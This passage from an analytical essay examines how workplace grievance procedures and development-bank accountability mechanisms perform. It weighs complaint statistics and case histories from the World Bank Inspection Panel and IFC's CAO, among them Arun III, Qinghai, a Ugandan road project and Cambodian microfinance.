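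Most complainants would not otherwise have sued. In a 1977 survey that Edelman and colleagues cite, 29 percent of people with a job discrimination problem did anything about it, and 15 percent of those went to an outside body. That is about four in a hundred people with such a problem, so internal procedures had few lawsuits to prevent. Any they did prevent might still have been important, because a single judgment can change the rules for everybody.

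The interviews can't show how often handlers mistook discrimination for something else. The researchers had no independent way to check, and they spoke only to handlers, who had reason to present their own work favourably.

### Women managers before and after

Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, measured the results of grievance procedures without relying on the people who ran them. They counted women managers because harassment is hard to count: a good program may encourage women to report more of it. Women often quit after being harassed, so a procedure that reduced harassment should lead to more women in management, and one that backfired should lead to fewer.

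In 2002, interviewers asked 805 private employers which policies they had introduced since 1971, and when. The researchers matched the answers to the yearly counts of staff by sex, race and occupation that larger employers file with the federal government. Their model compares each employer before and after it adopted a procedure, and adjusts for its other personnel policies and for trends in its state and industry.

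In the average workplace, women's share of management rose throughout this period, from 15 to 26 percent for white women and from 0.4 to 1.8 percent for Black women. A fall in these results therefore means fewer women managers than the model would otherwise predict.

| Women managers | All employers | Employers with the fewest women managers (under 6.7%) | Employers with the most (over 37.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
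| White | No clear change | No clear change | Possible fall |
| Black | No clear change | Fall | No clear change |
| Hispanic | No clear change | Fall | Rise |
| Asian-American | Fall | Fall | No clear change |

Dobbin and Kalev write in their abstract that grievance procedures "are followed by decreases in women managers". On average across all employers, that is true only for Asian-American women. The evidence is more convincing for employers where men held nearly all the management jobs. There, the share of managers who were Black, Hispanic or Asian-American women fell after the employer adopted a procedure. Dobbin and Kalev tested four groups at four levels of women in management, and sixteen estimates should produce about one false positive. They report five falls and one rise, too many to attribute to chance alone.

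Their explanation is retaliation. They cite a survey of federal workers in which 66 percent of women who filed a complaint suffered retaliation. Elsewhere, Dobbin says that half of all discrimination and harassment complaints lead to it. In other studies, women who complained ended up with worse careers and worse health than women who kept quiet. Alteri, Rubin and Park point out in *Two Wrongs Do Not Make a Right* (2023), an article on the US federal government, that retaliation also discourages other people from objecting.

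Dobbin also jokes that an accused harasser is more likely to be struck by lightning than to be transferred or lose his job. That can't be literally true, since one employer in the 1991 interviews had fired somebody in three of its ten cases. Another had done so in only two of ninety.

However, the women in these surveys were not the managers in the 805 companies, and Dobbin and Kalev had no data on who complained in those companies or what happened to them afterwards. The same fall would result if women left because they had complained and suffered for it, if they left because they had seen what happened to someone else, or if male managers promoted fewer women because they had come to see them as a legal risk.

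Training for managers did better. It taught them to recognize harassment and step in, and it treated them as allies of the victim. Among employers with the fewest women managers, it was followed by an estimated 16 percent rise in white women managers, which would take a company where they were 5 percent of managers to only about 5.8 percent. Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women gained 14 to 16 percent, but only where women already held more than 37.5 percent of management jobs. Training for ordinary employees, which mostly listed forbidden behaviour, led to a fall in white women managers and no gains for the other groups.

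Training managers did not make the grievance procedures work any better. Dobbin and Kalev suggest replacing or supplementing the procedures with independent ombudspersons who hear complaints in confidence, or with online systems that hold a report until someone else accuses the same person. The online systems would directly address individualization, but Dobbin and Kalev did not test either proposal.

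### Companies already in trouble

A company may adopt a grievance procedure because women are already suing or leaving, in which case the decline would have continued whatever the company did. Comparing each employer with itself over time accounts for permanent differences between employers, such as being in a male-dominated industry, but not for a crisis that began shortly before the procedure was adopted.

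Manager training preceded gains, which counts against this explanation, because a company in trouble would presumably train its managers too. But a lawyer can have a company write a procedure the week a lawsuit arrives, whereas training every manager takes a budget and some commitment. Different kinds of employer may therefore have adopted the two programs.

The data have other weaknesses. By 2002, 98 percent of the employers had a harassment procedure, so the estimates depend on comparing early adopters with late ones. Respondents also had to report in 2002 when a policy had begun, sometimes decades earlier. And the number of women managers may be a poor measure of harassment of receptionists and cleaners.

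Other evidence points to weak procedures more than harmful ones. In federal surveys in 1980 and 1987, 42 percent of women reported experiencing at least one of six forms of harassment in the previous two years. In 1994 the figure was 44 percent, even though four fifths of federal workers by then knew how to file a grievance.

*The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination*, a later study using data from the US Postal Service, concludes that spending more on these procedures is unlikely to affect discrimination much. It also cites research in which most postal employees were satisfied with the grievance system. Together, these findings come close to showing that the system legitimates the employer without restraining it. But employees can be satisfied with a grievance system without accepting their employer's authority, and some of these employees may have been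 satisfied because the system solved their problem.

The same study cites evidence that discrimination lawsuits improved the make-up of employers' workforces. If both results hold up, outside pressure produced an improvement that the internal procedures did not.

### When an outsider decides

*The dual transformation of workplace dispute resolution* (Colvin 2003) distinguishes procedures in which managers decide complaints from those in which someone else does. Union contracts in the United States usually let the union take a grievance it can't settle with the company to an arbitrator whom both sides have agreed on, and the arbitrator's decision binds the company. In three 1960 cases brought by the Steelworkers, the Supreme Court told lower courts to enforce these decisions without reconsidering the merits.

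James Smith drove heavy trucks for Eastern Associated Coal. The company tried to fire him in 1996 after he tested positive for marijuana, but an arbitrator reinstated him with a suspension and five years of random drug tests. He tested positive again the following year. The company again tried to fire him, and an arbitrator reinstated him on stricter terms. The company then went to court, arguing that public policy forbade letting him drive for it again. In 2000 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company.

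The procedure stopped the company from firing a man it badly wanted to fire, whether or not that was the right result. This is still only step one on the four-step scale, since one man kept his job and no rule changed. The wider effect is probably that managers don't fire people without good evidence because they expect an arbitrator to reverse them. That effect is hard to measure, even from the share of cases that workers win, because unions drop weak grievances and companies settle the ones they expect to lose, which leaves arbitrators with the close ones.

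The outside decision maker is only part of the explanation. The union also helps the worker, because it knows the contract, pays for the case and can file for a whole department at once. Some employers require staff without a union to use private arbitration instead of going to court. That arbitrator is also an outsider, but the company wrote the rules and will return with other cases, while the worker will probably appear only once.

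Union arbitration has limits too. The arbitrator applies the contract and can't rewrite it, which was Burawoy's point about the factory where he worked. Arbitration also openly absorbs protest, though workers get a binding decision in return. Unions generally promise not to strike over matters that an arbitrator can decide, and in 1957 the Supreme Court described the employer's agreement to arbitrate as what it gave in exchange for that promise. Companies accepted the bargain because a strike in the middle of a contract would usually have cost them more than occasionally having to take back a worker like James Smith.

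## What the complaint records of development banks show

Arbitrators twice overruled the company that tried to fire James Smith, but people who complain to a development bank have no arbitrator who can overrule it. Unlike most employers, though, the banks publish registers of the complaints they receive, and researchers have used these to trace the outcomes of more than two thousand complaints. The results look dismal or fairly respectable depending on which complaints are counted.

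### From complaint to remedy

Park (2019) compiled all the known complaints to six accountability mechanisms from 1994 to 2016. They received 821 complaints and registered 422. They considered 124 suitable for mediation and investigated 118, though some complaints may have gone through both. Of these, 43 agreements and 56 cases in which investigators had found a breach of the bank's rules were later monitored. Even if none of these overlap, only 99 of the 821 complaints, or 12 percent, reached monitoring.

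Such percentages easily mislead because they depend on which complaints are counted. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) investigated 21 of the 138 complaints it received, or 15 percent, while the World Bank's Inspection Panel investigated 36 of 116, or 31 percent. But the EBRD had registered only 29 complaints and the Panel 89, so the EBRD investigated 72 percent of registered complaints and the Panel 40 percent. A bank can raise this second percentage by registering fewer complaints.

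Accountability Counsel, an advocacy group that helps communities file complaints, has since tracked more cases through the same process in *Charting the path of every single complaint* (2024), which covers 1,644 closed complaints to 18 mechanisms. The mechanisms closed 700 almost immediately after filing, 329 after registration and 125 after assessing eligibility. Only 30 percent reached an investigation or mediation.

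Investigators found that the bank had broken its own rules in 188 of the 282 cases they examined, and mediation produced an agreement in 121 of 175. Accountability Counsel could confirm that monitoring had continued until everything was done in only 11 of the 188 cases with violations and 20 of the 121 with agreements, though gaps in the published records probably partly explain these low numbers.

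*Do Accountability Mechanisms Remediate Harm?*, a leaflet from the same group, reports that 155 of 1,897 closed complaints, or about 8%, led to some remedial action.

| Complaints that... | Number | The 155 as a share of these |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism closed | 1,897 | 8% |
| It found eligible | 710 | 22% |
| Ended in an investigation report or an agreement | 495 | 31% |
| Led to a commitment by the bank or its client | 260 | 60% |

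All four percentages describe the same 155 complaints. A village deciding whether to file should start from the 8 percent, although its chances are better if its complaint clearly falls within the mechanism's mandate. The 60 percent is the right figure for judging whether banks and their clients keep their promises.

None of the four measures how often the banks did what they should have done, because not every complaint deserved a remedy. The mechanisms rejected some complaints as outside their mandate and forwarded others to another department. Those closures may have been reasonable. Closing a case because the bank has stopped funding the project is harder to defend, since people may have been harmed while the bank was still funding it. For many complaints, particularly those filed before 2020, the mechanisms published no reason for the closure.

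That gap matters because 1,187 of the 1,897 complaints ended before the mechanism had found them eligible. The ruler in the earlier example could improve its success rate by declaring the expensive complaints ineligible. The registers don't show that the banks do this, but they often contain too little information to rule it out.

The most comprehensive study so far, Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025), covers 2,270 complaints filed with 16 mechanisms through 2022. Most of its results exclude the European Investment Bank because the bank published too little about outcomes. Of the 1,796 closed complaints filed with the other mechanisms, 255 (14 percent) led to a commitment and 174 (10 percent) led to at least one completed commitment.

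The study gives two figures for the share of eligible complaints that led to a completed commitment. The share is 31 percent in the summary but 43 percent, or 193 of 448, in the body. The 193 exceeds the 174 the study found among all closed complaints, apparently because it counts separately some complaints that a mechanism had merged. Together, the figures suggest that the bank or its client completed a commitment in about one in ten closed complaints and roughly three to four in ten eligible ones.

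### What the banks and their clients did

A complaint counts as a success if it leads to one completed commitment, which is a low standard. A complaint about a dam that displaced 200 families would count even if the bank only retrained its staff. Accountability Counsel's *A mirror and a map for the next generation of Accountability Mechanisms* (2025) nonetheless describes the result as one concrete remedy for every ten grievances, which credits the banks with more remedy than the data support.

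Across all the complaints, Accountability Counsel identified 1,758 commitments, of which banks and their clients had completed 900. The most common kind was a change in the bank's working procedures, with 109 completed. The completed commitments also included 55 guidance notes or manuals, 35 cash payments, 8 grants of land, 17 changes to a bank's formal policies and 3 cancelled projects.

On the four-step scale, the cash and land belong at step one and the cancellations at step two or, if the bank badly wanted the project, step four. The procedures, manuals and policies could reach step three only if staff behaved differently afterwards, and the count shows just that the bank adopted them. Because it counts promises, it may also miss a project that a borrower abandoned on its own after a critical report.

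Mediation produced 50 of the 69 commitments to pay cash, while investigations produced 21 of the 22 commitments to change a bank's policy. One would expect this from how each procedure works, but it leaves complainants with an awkward choice. A farmer whose field has been flooded is more likely to get money through mediation, but an investigation is more likely to lead to a policy change that protects farmers elsewhere.

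Banks also completed 61 percent of their commitments to change operations, including procedures, manuals and training, but only 46 percent of those on compensation and 40 percent of those on restoring livelihoods. That fits the earlier example of a ruler who concedes only what is easy to give. But writing a manual also takes less time than re-establishing a village's fishing, so more of the livelihood commitments may still have been in progress when the researchers looked.

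Completion rates also depend on who reports them. The rate was 69 percent for the Inspection Panel's cases and 50 percent for CAO's. But CAO monitors action plans itself, whereas the Panel's figures come mostly from World Bank managers. These managers have reported on their own plans twice a year since 2016, most recently in the World Bank's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025). At a geothermal project in Kenya, Management reported that it had completed every action, but residents told Accountability Counsel that 14 families had needed new houses and only five were built. Weaker checking may therefore explain part of the Panel's higher rate.

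CAO (2025) reported that IFC's action plans had adopted 88 percent of CAO's compliance recommendations in the year to June 2025. This figure measures what IFC agreed to do. But when Accountability Counsel counted the commitments in CAO's older cases, about half were complete.

Some errors instead understate how often complaints succeed. Accountability Counsel counted only the results of formal investigations or mediations. It notes that the Inspection Panel closes as many complaints outside its formal process as within it, and some of those complainants got what they wanted through an informal arrangement. The count also leaves out confidential agreements.

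### Why complainants need allies

*Accountability enablers?* (Gunaydin and Park, 2024) examines who files complaints and who succeeds, using 500 complaints to the World Bank Group and four regional development banks. Most came from local people and organizations rather than foreign campaigners. But people in developing countries got good results more often when a national or international NGO helped them. Domestic groups were especially effective in mediation and international ones in compliance investigations, plausibly because domestic groups know the company and local officials, while international groups know the bank's policies and how to prove a breach.

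Accountability Counsel's public database suggests how much more often complaints reach an outcome when a civil society organization supports them. According to Accountability Console's *Complaints*, 26 percent of all complaints had such support, compared with 49 percent of those with outcomes. If 100 out of 1,000 complaints had an outcome, that would include 49 of the 260 supported complaints, or 19 percent, and 51 of the 740 others, or 7 percent.

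In a newer count that uses a stricter definition, only 15 percent of cases had verified support. Margaux Day, who runs Accountability Counsel, says in *A one-stop shop for accountability* (Thapa 2026) that supported complaints are three times as likely to be eligible and twice as likely to result in remedial action. If both ratios refer to all complaints, the whole advantage comes from the eligibility stage. Among eligible complaints, the supported ones would be somewhat less likely than the rest to result in remedial action, perhaps because an unsupported complaint has to be very strong to be found eligible.

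Some of the advantage must also come from how NGOs choose cases. Day says her group receives about two requests for help a week, which she calls "an overwhelming demand". A group with that many requests will tend to take on people with good evidence, who might have done better than average without the group's help. Because NGOs don't choose cases at random, the data can't separate the effect of their help from the strength of the cases that receive it.

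Even so, dependence on outsiders is a serious weakness in a procedure for people without power, and it fits the pattern Selznick found at the TVA.

### The argument that complaint procedures are tragic

The international law scholars Giedre Jokubauskaite and David Rossati draw a much more radical conclusion in *A tragedy of juridification in international development finance* (2021). They argue that the steady growth of environmental and social policies, and of procedures for enforcing them, further marginalizes the people it should protect. They use "juridification" to mean turning political conflicts into questions of whether someone followed a rule.

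When NGOs see a development bank harm people, they demand stricter rules and a better complaint procedure, and often get them. Banks have reason to agree, because they compete for donors' money and borrowers' projects, and respectable safeguards make a bank more attractive to donors and financial markets. But a bank can't let the rules get in the way of lending, so it practises what Jokubauskaite and Rossati call legal avoidance, a term from tax law for respecting a rule while defeating its purpose. When campaigners asked the World Bank to limit greenhouse gases from its projects, it agreed only to measure them. When they asked it to protect human rights, it included that aspiration in the mission statement of its new framework but not in the binding provisions. NGOs respond to such avoidance by demanding better rules, which restarts the cycle.

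Their best evidence about complaints comes from three hydropower projects that the EBRD financed in Georgia. A local NGO complained about the first in 2011, and in 2014 the EBRD's complaint mechanism found that the bank had failed to assess the risks to the river properly. The same NGO complained that the bank was taking a similar approach at a second plant. In 2017 the mechanism again found a breach, but it declined to consider the first case because it had no formal system of precedent. In 2018 villagers complained about a third plant, raising several of the same issues. The first two cases had led to staff training, a guidance note, monitoring and more disclosure, but the bank had continued to approve dams in Georgia.

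This is individualization at the level of whole projects. Each complaint came from a group and concerned an entire river, but the mechanism still treated a repeated fault as a series of unrelated ones. It also blamed the staff who prepared each loan rather than the directors who approved one loan after another. Under a system of precedent, the mechanism would have had no reason to ignore the first case when it handled later ones.

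There is less evidence for the broader claim that complaining leaves people worse off. Jokubauskaite and Rossati cite a 2016 count of 758 complaints, 81 percent of which never reached a resolution, but they accept that this doesn't prove avoidance. They argue that filing uses up scarce energy and expertise, and that demonstrations or civil disobedience could also force a bank to talk. That may be so, but to show it they would need to compare communities that filed with similar ones that only protested, and they don't attempt this. They also acknowledge that complaints can bring compensation and inspire people to organize.

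The complainants seem to disagree with the radical conclusion. Most of those Accountability Counsel interviewed said they would file again, although the process had not fully repaired the harm. This could mean that complaining is worthwhile, or that they had nowhere else to go. One interview is better evidence for absorption. A complainant in a CAO mediation over Phnom Penh's airport said that the conditions for taking part made CAO seem to side with the authorities, who were also stopping people from protesting.

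### More open banks with the same incentives

Park is less pessimistic about the procedures but almost as pessimistic about their effect on the banks. She writes that the mechanisms improved a good deal over two decades, and she gives American pressure much of the credit. Several mechanisms at first had no right to decide which complaints to investigate, but later gained it. Most also let complainants choose between mediation and an investigation. All of them now publish registers of their cases, so anyone can count them.

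But Park's *The Good Hegemon* concludes that the mechanisms "do not challenge the Banks culture of lending". The practical problem, according to her 2019 paper, is that banks still reward staff more for making loans than for how the projects turn out. An official whose promotion depends on getting a dam approved this year has little reason to worry about an investigation that may start after she has moved to another country's portfolio. In the Chinese pollution experiment, complaints seemed to work best on regulators who were close to promotion. A bank could apply this by making findings of non-compliance affect the careers of the people responsible. Park similarly recommends tying incentives to project performance.

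Her conclusion is compatible with the 109 completed changes to procedures. A bank can improve how it consults villagers, handles resettlement and writes its manuals while its staff still succeed by lending. Those improvements would restrain how the bank carries out projects but have very little effect on which projects it wants.

### The channel at the construction site

Since October 2018 the World Bank has required borrowers to set up a complaint channel in every investment project, usually under the ministry or agency in charge. Far more people will encounter these channels than will ever write to the Inspection Panel. In *Gaining Traction or Spinning Wheels?*, a World Bank research paper that does not represent the Bank's official views, Pfeil and Agarwal write that these channels "send the message that project implementers care about project-affected people".

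This is a very frank statement of legitimation, although Pfeil and Agarwal clearly want the message to be true. They say a channel should also provide remedies, warn managers about problems early and improve project design. They quote an Asian Development Bank publication that presents absorption as another benefit, saying people "could resolve their grievances without approaching the judiciary". Avoiding court can also help the complainant, since a case may take years and cost more than her field is worth.

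Many of the channels did not do much of anything. In September 2020, 69 percent of the Bank's 1,876 active projects had one, and the Bank had evidence that 70 percent of these were receiving and processing complaints:

0.69 × 0.70 ≈ 0.48

Fewer than half of all projects had a channel that demonstrably worked. Some of the others were older projects that the 2018 rule did not cover. One World Bank specialist described the worst channels to the researchers as "artificial spinning machines without outcomes". In 2016 the Bank's corporate scorecard included the percentage of registered complaints about project benefits that staff had resolved, but the Bank later dropped it.

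### Complaints that nobody files

By May 2026, the World Bank's Inspection Panel had received 186 complaints, 52 of them from Africa, according to Bradlow. It registered another in June, about a river basin in Tanzania. The total averages about six a year, for a bank that may have well over a thousand projects under way at once. The low number could mean that the projects seldom harm anyone or that staff fix most problems early. It could also mean that people have never heard of the Panel or are afraid that others would find out they had complained.

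Fear is part of the explanation. Accountability Counsel interviewed people about 25 complaints, and in 21 of them (84 percent), interviewees described retaliation, violence or threats. The researchers had picked cases that seemed to have ended well, and most interviewees had help from an NGO. The researchers also left out some people who would have found it too painful to retell their story. Those choices probably hide some of the worst experiences. But some of the violence was a response to protests against the project and might have happened without any complaint.

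Mosenda writes in *Silenced by Fear* (2025) that some communities decide not to file because the risk is too great. The mechanisms accept confidential complaints but not anonymous ones, and in a small village people can usually work out who signed. In one Ugandan case, at least 16 people suffered gunshot wounds after their community complained to the African Development Bank and campaigned against an irrigation project. If a neighbouring village heard about this and stayed silent, it would not appear in any complaint database. If the most dangerous governments deter the most complaints, their projects will look the safest in the records.

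Involving a bank can also protect people. Complainants in Cambodia and Indonesia told Accountability Counsel that threats had decreased once the bank or its mechanism got involved. In Uganda, a company stopped intimidating people after the World Bank sent a strongly worded letter. The banks evidently have some power over how their clients treat critics, so their failure to use it more often is partly a choice.

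The registers also miss people who have no grounds for a complaint under the banks' rules. Jokubauskaite and Rossati point out that bank policies grant indigenous peoples specific rights that other peasants and rural communities don't get. A farmer outside the protected group may have a weaker claim than an indigenous neighbour who lost the same amount of land. Park notes that people affected by a project also lose their recourse against the bank when the company repays its loan early.

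### Projects that never happened

A complaint channel may have its largest effect on projects that a bank never finances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank would have funded forty large dams in a decade, but its staff drop ten of them because they fear an investigation. People near three of the remaining thirty complain, and one group gets compensation. The complaint register will list three complaints and one remedy but not the ten valleys that were never flooded, so the channel will look weak.

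Complaint counts cannot measure whether complaints deter risky projects, because a low count could mean either that the procedure is a good deterrent or that people have given up on it. The banks' lending records would provide a better test. If complaints deter risky projects, a bank should propose fewer dams, or design them more cautiously, in places where it has recently faced an investigation than in similar places where it hasn't. The comparison would have to account for the bad projects that lead to complaints, since a bank might avoid another dam after a disastrous one even if nobody had filed a complaint.

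A researcher would also need to check where the money went. Jokubauskaite and Rossati observe that borrowers can turn to lenders with weaker safeguards. If the government builds eight of the ten abandoned dams with such a lender's money, the channel has restrained the bank, but families in eight valleys still lose their homes and now have nobody to complain to. Risk can also shift within a bank's own lending. Park describes a growing share of lending that goes through commercial banks and investment funds, which choose the projects themselves. Complaint mechanisms have much more trouble tracing harm from these loans. If a bank has fewer dams on its books, it might only be funding them indirectly.

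Deterring a project is not always a gain, either. Some of the ten dams might have supplied electricity to far more people than they displaced, with compensation the displaced families would have accepted. A loan officer who fears complaints has reason to avoid any project that moves people, including projects that would compensate them well. This is still restraint, but whether it helps anyone depends on which projects the officer gives up.

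## Case histories of complaints against the World Bank Group

A register can record that a bank dropped a project after a complaint, but not whether it would have done so anyway. Case histories help answer that question by showing who else was putting pressure on the bank and when it changed its mind. They also show how complaint bodies began. The World Bank created the Inspection Panel because Indian villagers, campaigners in Washington and the US Congress left it little choice.

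### A dam without a complaint channel

In 1985 the Bank agreed to lend $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada river. The reservoir would flood the homes and fields of at least 100,000 people. Villagers marched, fasted and refused to move, and in 1989 Medha Patkar, who led many of the protests, testified at a hearing in the US House of Representatives. The Bank eventually commissioned an independent review under Bradford Morse, a former head of the United Nations Development Programme. Morse's team reported in 1992 that the Bank had broken its own policies on resettlement and the environment, and advised it to step back from the project. The Board voted to continue on stricter conditions. India struggled to meet them and gave up the rest of the loan in March 1993.

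The protesters got the Bank to withdraw from Sardar Sarovar, a major dam, before the Panel existed. The case is therefore a useful benchmark for later ones, in which people protested and filed complaints at the same time. The withdrawal may have done little for people in the valley, however, since India finished the dam with its own money.

Campaigners wanted a permanent version of Morse's review that any affected community could use. They found an ally in Barney Frank, who chaired the House subcommittee that authorized American contributions to the Bank. He held hearings in 1993 and made clear that the next contribution to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries depended on a complaint body and more open records. The Board created the Panel that September. Congress then authorized two years of contributions instead of the usual three, to see what the Bank did before paying the rest.

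Park argues in *The Good Hegemon* that the campaigners could not have won without the United States. As the largest shareholder, it could attach conditions to its money, use its votes on the Board and lobby other governments. It later demanded similar bodies at the other development banks, even when campaigners and other governments showed little interest.

According to Park, the banks resisted, but rarely by refusing outright. Most bargained for their managers to have a larger role in investigations. They made the new bodies hard to reach, gave investigators information that was mostly for show, and failed to act on findings. Some staff withheld evidence or tried to talk people out of complaining. The later improvements came from reviews that the United States insisted on every two or three years. Park concludes that the banks now accept a duty to correct harm but have not made preventing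 it part of their lending.

Credit for the Panel itself is hard to divide between Congress and the campaigners, because Frank acted on what the campaigners brought him. The spread of complaint bodies to other banks is better evidence for Park's view. If she is right, these bodies also depend on one government's continued interest, a weakness that doesn't appear in their written rules.

### Arun III in Nepal

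The Panel received its first complaint in October 1994. Opponents of Arun III, a hydroelectric dam planned for a Himalayan valley, argued that smaller plants would suit Nepal better and that families who had lost land to the access road had received too little compensation. The dam would have cost about $1 billion, more than Nepal's government spent in a year, and the Bank planned to provide $175 million.

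The Board allowed an investigation into the environmental assessment, resettlement and the treatment of indigenous people. The Panel reported in June 1995 that staff had not fully followed the Bank's policies. James Wolfensohn, who became the Bank's president that month, asked Maurice Strong, a Canadian businessman and former UN environment chief, for a separate opinion. In August Wolfensohn announced that the Bank would not finance the dam.

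Abandoning Arun III belongs at step four of the four-step scale, since the Bank's managers had wanted the dam for years. But the complaint was only one of several causes. Nepali and foreign groups had campaigned against the dam well before they filed, and Nepal's newly elected government had questioned the terms of the loan. Wolfensohn had inherited the project and had no personal stake in it. His stated reasons for dropping it were mostly about the financial risk to Nepal. Opponents had also made that argument, but it was largely outside what the Board had let the Panel investigate.

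The complaint's clearest effect was probably to delay the Board's vote on the loan. The Panel had no power to stop the project, but the Board was unlikely to approve the loan while an investigation was open. If the Board had approved it at the end of 1994, Wolfensohn would have had to cancel the loan, which is much harder than declining to propose one.

In 2018 an Indian state-owned company began work on a larger dam in the same valley. Families there can't complain to the Inspection Panel about the dam because the World Bank isn't financing it.

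### Qinghai in China

In 1999 the Bank proposed to help China move nearly 58,000 poor farmers to a part of Qinghai province where Tibetans and Mongols had traditionally lived. Campaigners for Tibet said that the newcomers, most of them Han Chinese or Muslim Hui, would swamp the local population. They protested outside the Bank, lobbied Congress and filed a complaint with the Panel. The United States and Germany voted against the project, but the Board approved it that June, agreeing only to withhold money for the Qinghai part until the Panel had looked into it.

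In a severe report in April 2000, the Panel found that staff had put the project in too low an environmental risk category and that local people had been too afraid to speak freely when the Bank consulted them. Management offered to carry out more studies and then go ahead. In July the Board insisted on deciding again once the studies were done. China then withdrew its request and said it would use its own money.

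The complaint's effect is easier to see here than at Arun III because of the order of events. In June 1999, protests, lobbying and an American vote against the project did not stop it. A year later the same Board refused to let Management proceed on its own terms, and the main change since then was the Panel's report. The protests still mattered, because without them the Board might have accepted Management's promise of further studies, as boards often do. The complaint seems to have been necessary to the result, but not enough on its own.

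This case also belongs at step four, although China made the final decision. The Bank lost a project that its managers had defended for a year to keep one of its largest borrowers happy. It is much less clear how the case helped Tibetans in Qinghai, because China could resettle people there without the Bank, and foreign researchers couldn't easily check. In August 1999, Chinese police detained two foreign researchers and their Tibetan translator, who were visiting the area to look into the project.

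### The road in western Uganda

The World Bank was financing a road between Kamwenge and Fort Portal in Uganda. The contractor's workers moved into villages along the route, and some sexually abused local girls. Several of the girls became pregnant and left school. Residents wrote to the Bank's Inspection Panel in December 2014 and filed a fuller complaint in September 2015. It also covered dust, dangerous traffic and unpaid compensation for land. The Bank suspended payments that autumn and cancelled its funding in December, eight months before the Panel finished its report.

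The complaint deserves most of the credit here. The villagers had help from a Ugandan children's charity, but no international campaign, no large shareholder objecting on the Board, and no new president looking for projects to drop. Bank staff had supervised the road project for years without noticing the abuse. They might have learned of it later from the charity or a newspaper, but there is little sign they were about to.

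The case also had results at more steps of the scale than the dams did. The Bank paid for counselling, health care and help with schooling for girls in the area (step one) and withdrew from the road (step two). It set up a task force on sexual violence in October 2016, issued guidance for large building projects in 2018, and since 2021 has been able to bar contractors from its projects for two years for failing to meet their obligations to prevent such abuse. Neither the #MeToo movement, which spread a year after the task force was set up, nor the 2018 scandal over Oxfam staff in Haiti can have prompted it, though both may have contributed to the later rules.

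Whether this amounts to step three depends on what happens at other building sites. A fall in abuse would be hard to detect, because workers who are better at asking about abuse will also record more of it. The power to bar a contractor at least gives companies a financial reason to care, unlike a guidance note alone.

When the Bank cancelled the loan, it gave up much of its influence over the contractor and over a government that still owed people compensation. Uganda carried on with the road. A bank that wants to protect people may sometimes do better by staying in the project and withholding payments until the borrower has put things right.

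### Bridge International Academies

IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, was slow to apply the lesson from Uganda. In 2014 it had invested in Bridge International Academies, a company that ran low-cost private schools in Kenya and several other countries. CAO staff were following up a 2018 complaint about other matters when they heard reports of child sexual abuse at the schools, and in 2020 CAO opened its own inquiry. It found that IFC had not considered the risk of such abuse when it invested or while it supervised the company. IFC sold its stake in 2022, more than five years after the Panel's report on Uganda.

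Most of the rules the Bank wrote after Uganda dealt with construction contracts, so they did not strictly apply to a school. But the general lesson, that a project can give adults new power over children, applies even more to a school than to a road. IFC has its own staff, policies and complaint body, and nobody seems to have been responsible for passing the Bank's lesson on to IFC.

In 2023 the Intercept, an American news site, alleged that IFC's managers had interfered with CAO's inquiry. According to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance*, the law firm Freshfields then found no "intent to obstruct or frustrate" CAO, but concluded that IFC could have cooperated in a "more timely, efficient, and rigorous manner". In March 2024 the Group's president, Ajay Banga, apologized, and the Board approved support services for survivors,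 though not the direct compensation advocates wanted. This is redress at step one, and the press coverage probably helped bring it about.

CAO could start this inquiry without a complaint from the children or their parents. If it had needed one, it might never have investigated.

### Eighteen borrowers in Cambodia

Unlike the cases above, the Cambodian microfinance case tested what happens when the Board rejects the complaint body's conclusion outright. Two NGOs, LICADHO and Equitable Cambodia, complained in 2022 on behalf of borrowers from six lenders that IFC had funded directly or through investment funds.

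Microfinance started as small loans to poor people whom banks would not serve. In Cambodia it became a large commercial business that lends mostly against land. According to CAO's *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC's Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025), the average loan rose from $409 in 2006 (67 percent of national income per head) to $4,578 in 2023 (188 percent). A study funded by the World Bank had called borrowers' inability to repay a "grave concern" as early as 2009, and a report IFC commissioned in 2020 found the market was saturated.

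The World's *World Bank rejects its own watchdog's findings* (2026) describes an indebted family in Ratanakiri province. Rochom Katael and Sal Theun borrowed nearly $8,000 from Amret, one of the six lenders, to grow cassava, but the harvest failed. The family earns about $750 a year and has borrowed about $37,000 in all from four lenders that IFC funded, which is about 49 years of income. Their daughter, who was 14 at the time and has since left school, says that a credit officer suggested selling her to a business known for sex work. Amret confirmed that he had suggested she start working to help repay the loan, but denied that he meant sex work.

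The 18 complainants gave CAO similar accounts:

- Fifteen had less to live on after selling farmland or other assets to repay their loans.
- Ten took children aged 13 to 17 out of school, and all of those children went to work.
- Twelve postponed medical treatment or suffered problems such as insomnia, depression or suicidal thoughts.
- Seventeen said that lenders' staff had threatened them, for example with the police, the courts or the loss of their home.

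This evidence is mostly testimony from people who hoped to have their debts reduced, and few of them had papers to prove a land sale. They kept their names from the lenders for fear of reprisals, so the lenders could not answer individual accusations. But the accounts match several independent studies, and IFC called the harms serious, denying only that they showed a breach of its policy.

### Whether the policy covered borrowers

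The dispute was about the scope of IFC's Sustainability Policy, which commits IFC to "do no harm" and to make sure that the costs of development do not fall disproportionately on the poor. CAO reasoned that the policy plainly protects borrowers with little money and limited literacy. It found nothing in the policy that excluded them, and IFC's list of things it won't finance has a clause specifically about microfinance on indigenous land. CAO therefore concluded that IFC had broken the policy by not requiring lenders to identify and protect vulnerable borrowers.

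IFC's *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026) replies that the policy covers what people do with a loan, not the loan itself. If a farmer borrows to plant cassava, the cassava field is the business activity that IFC supports, so IFC must consider whether it harms the neighbours or the workers. How the lender treats the farmer is a matter of consumer protection, which IFC handles separately through financial checks and clauses in its contracts with lenders.

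IFC's argument that its policy does not cover effects on customers is stronger than its critics usually acknowledge. A footnote in the policy defines social impacts as effects on the "surrounding community and workers", with no mention of customers. IFC also points out that the EBRD and the Asian Development Bank limit consumer protection under their environmental and social policies to product safety, although the European Investment Bank has taken the opposite approach. CAO is not allowed to judge whether a policy is adequate, and IFC accused it of broadening this one retroactively.

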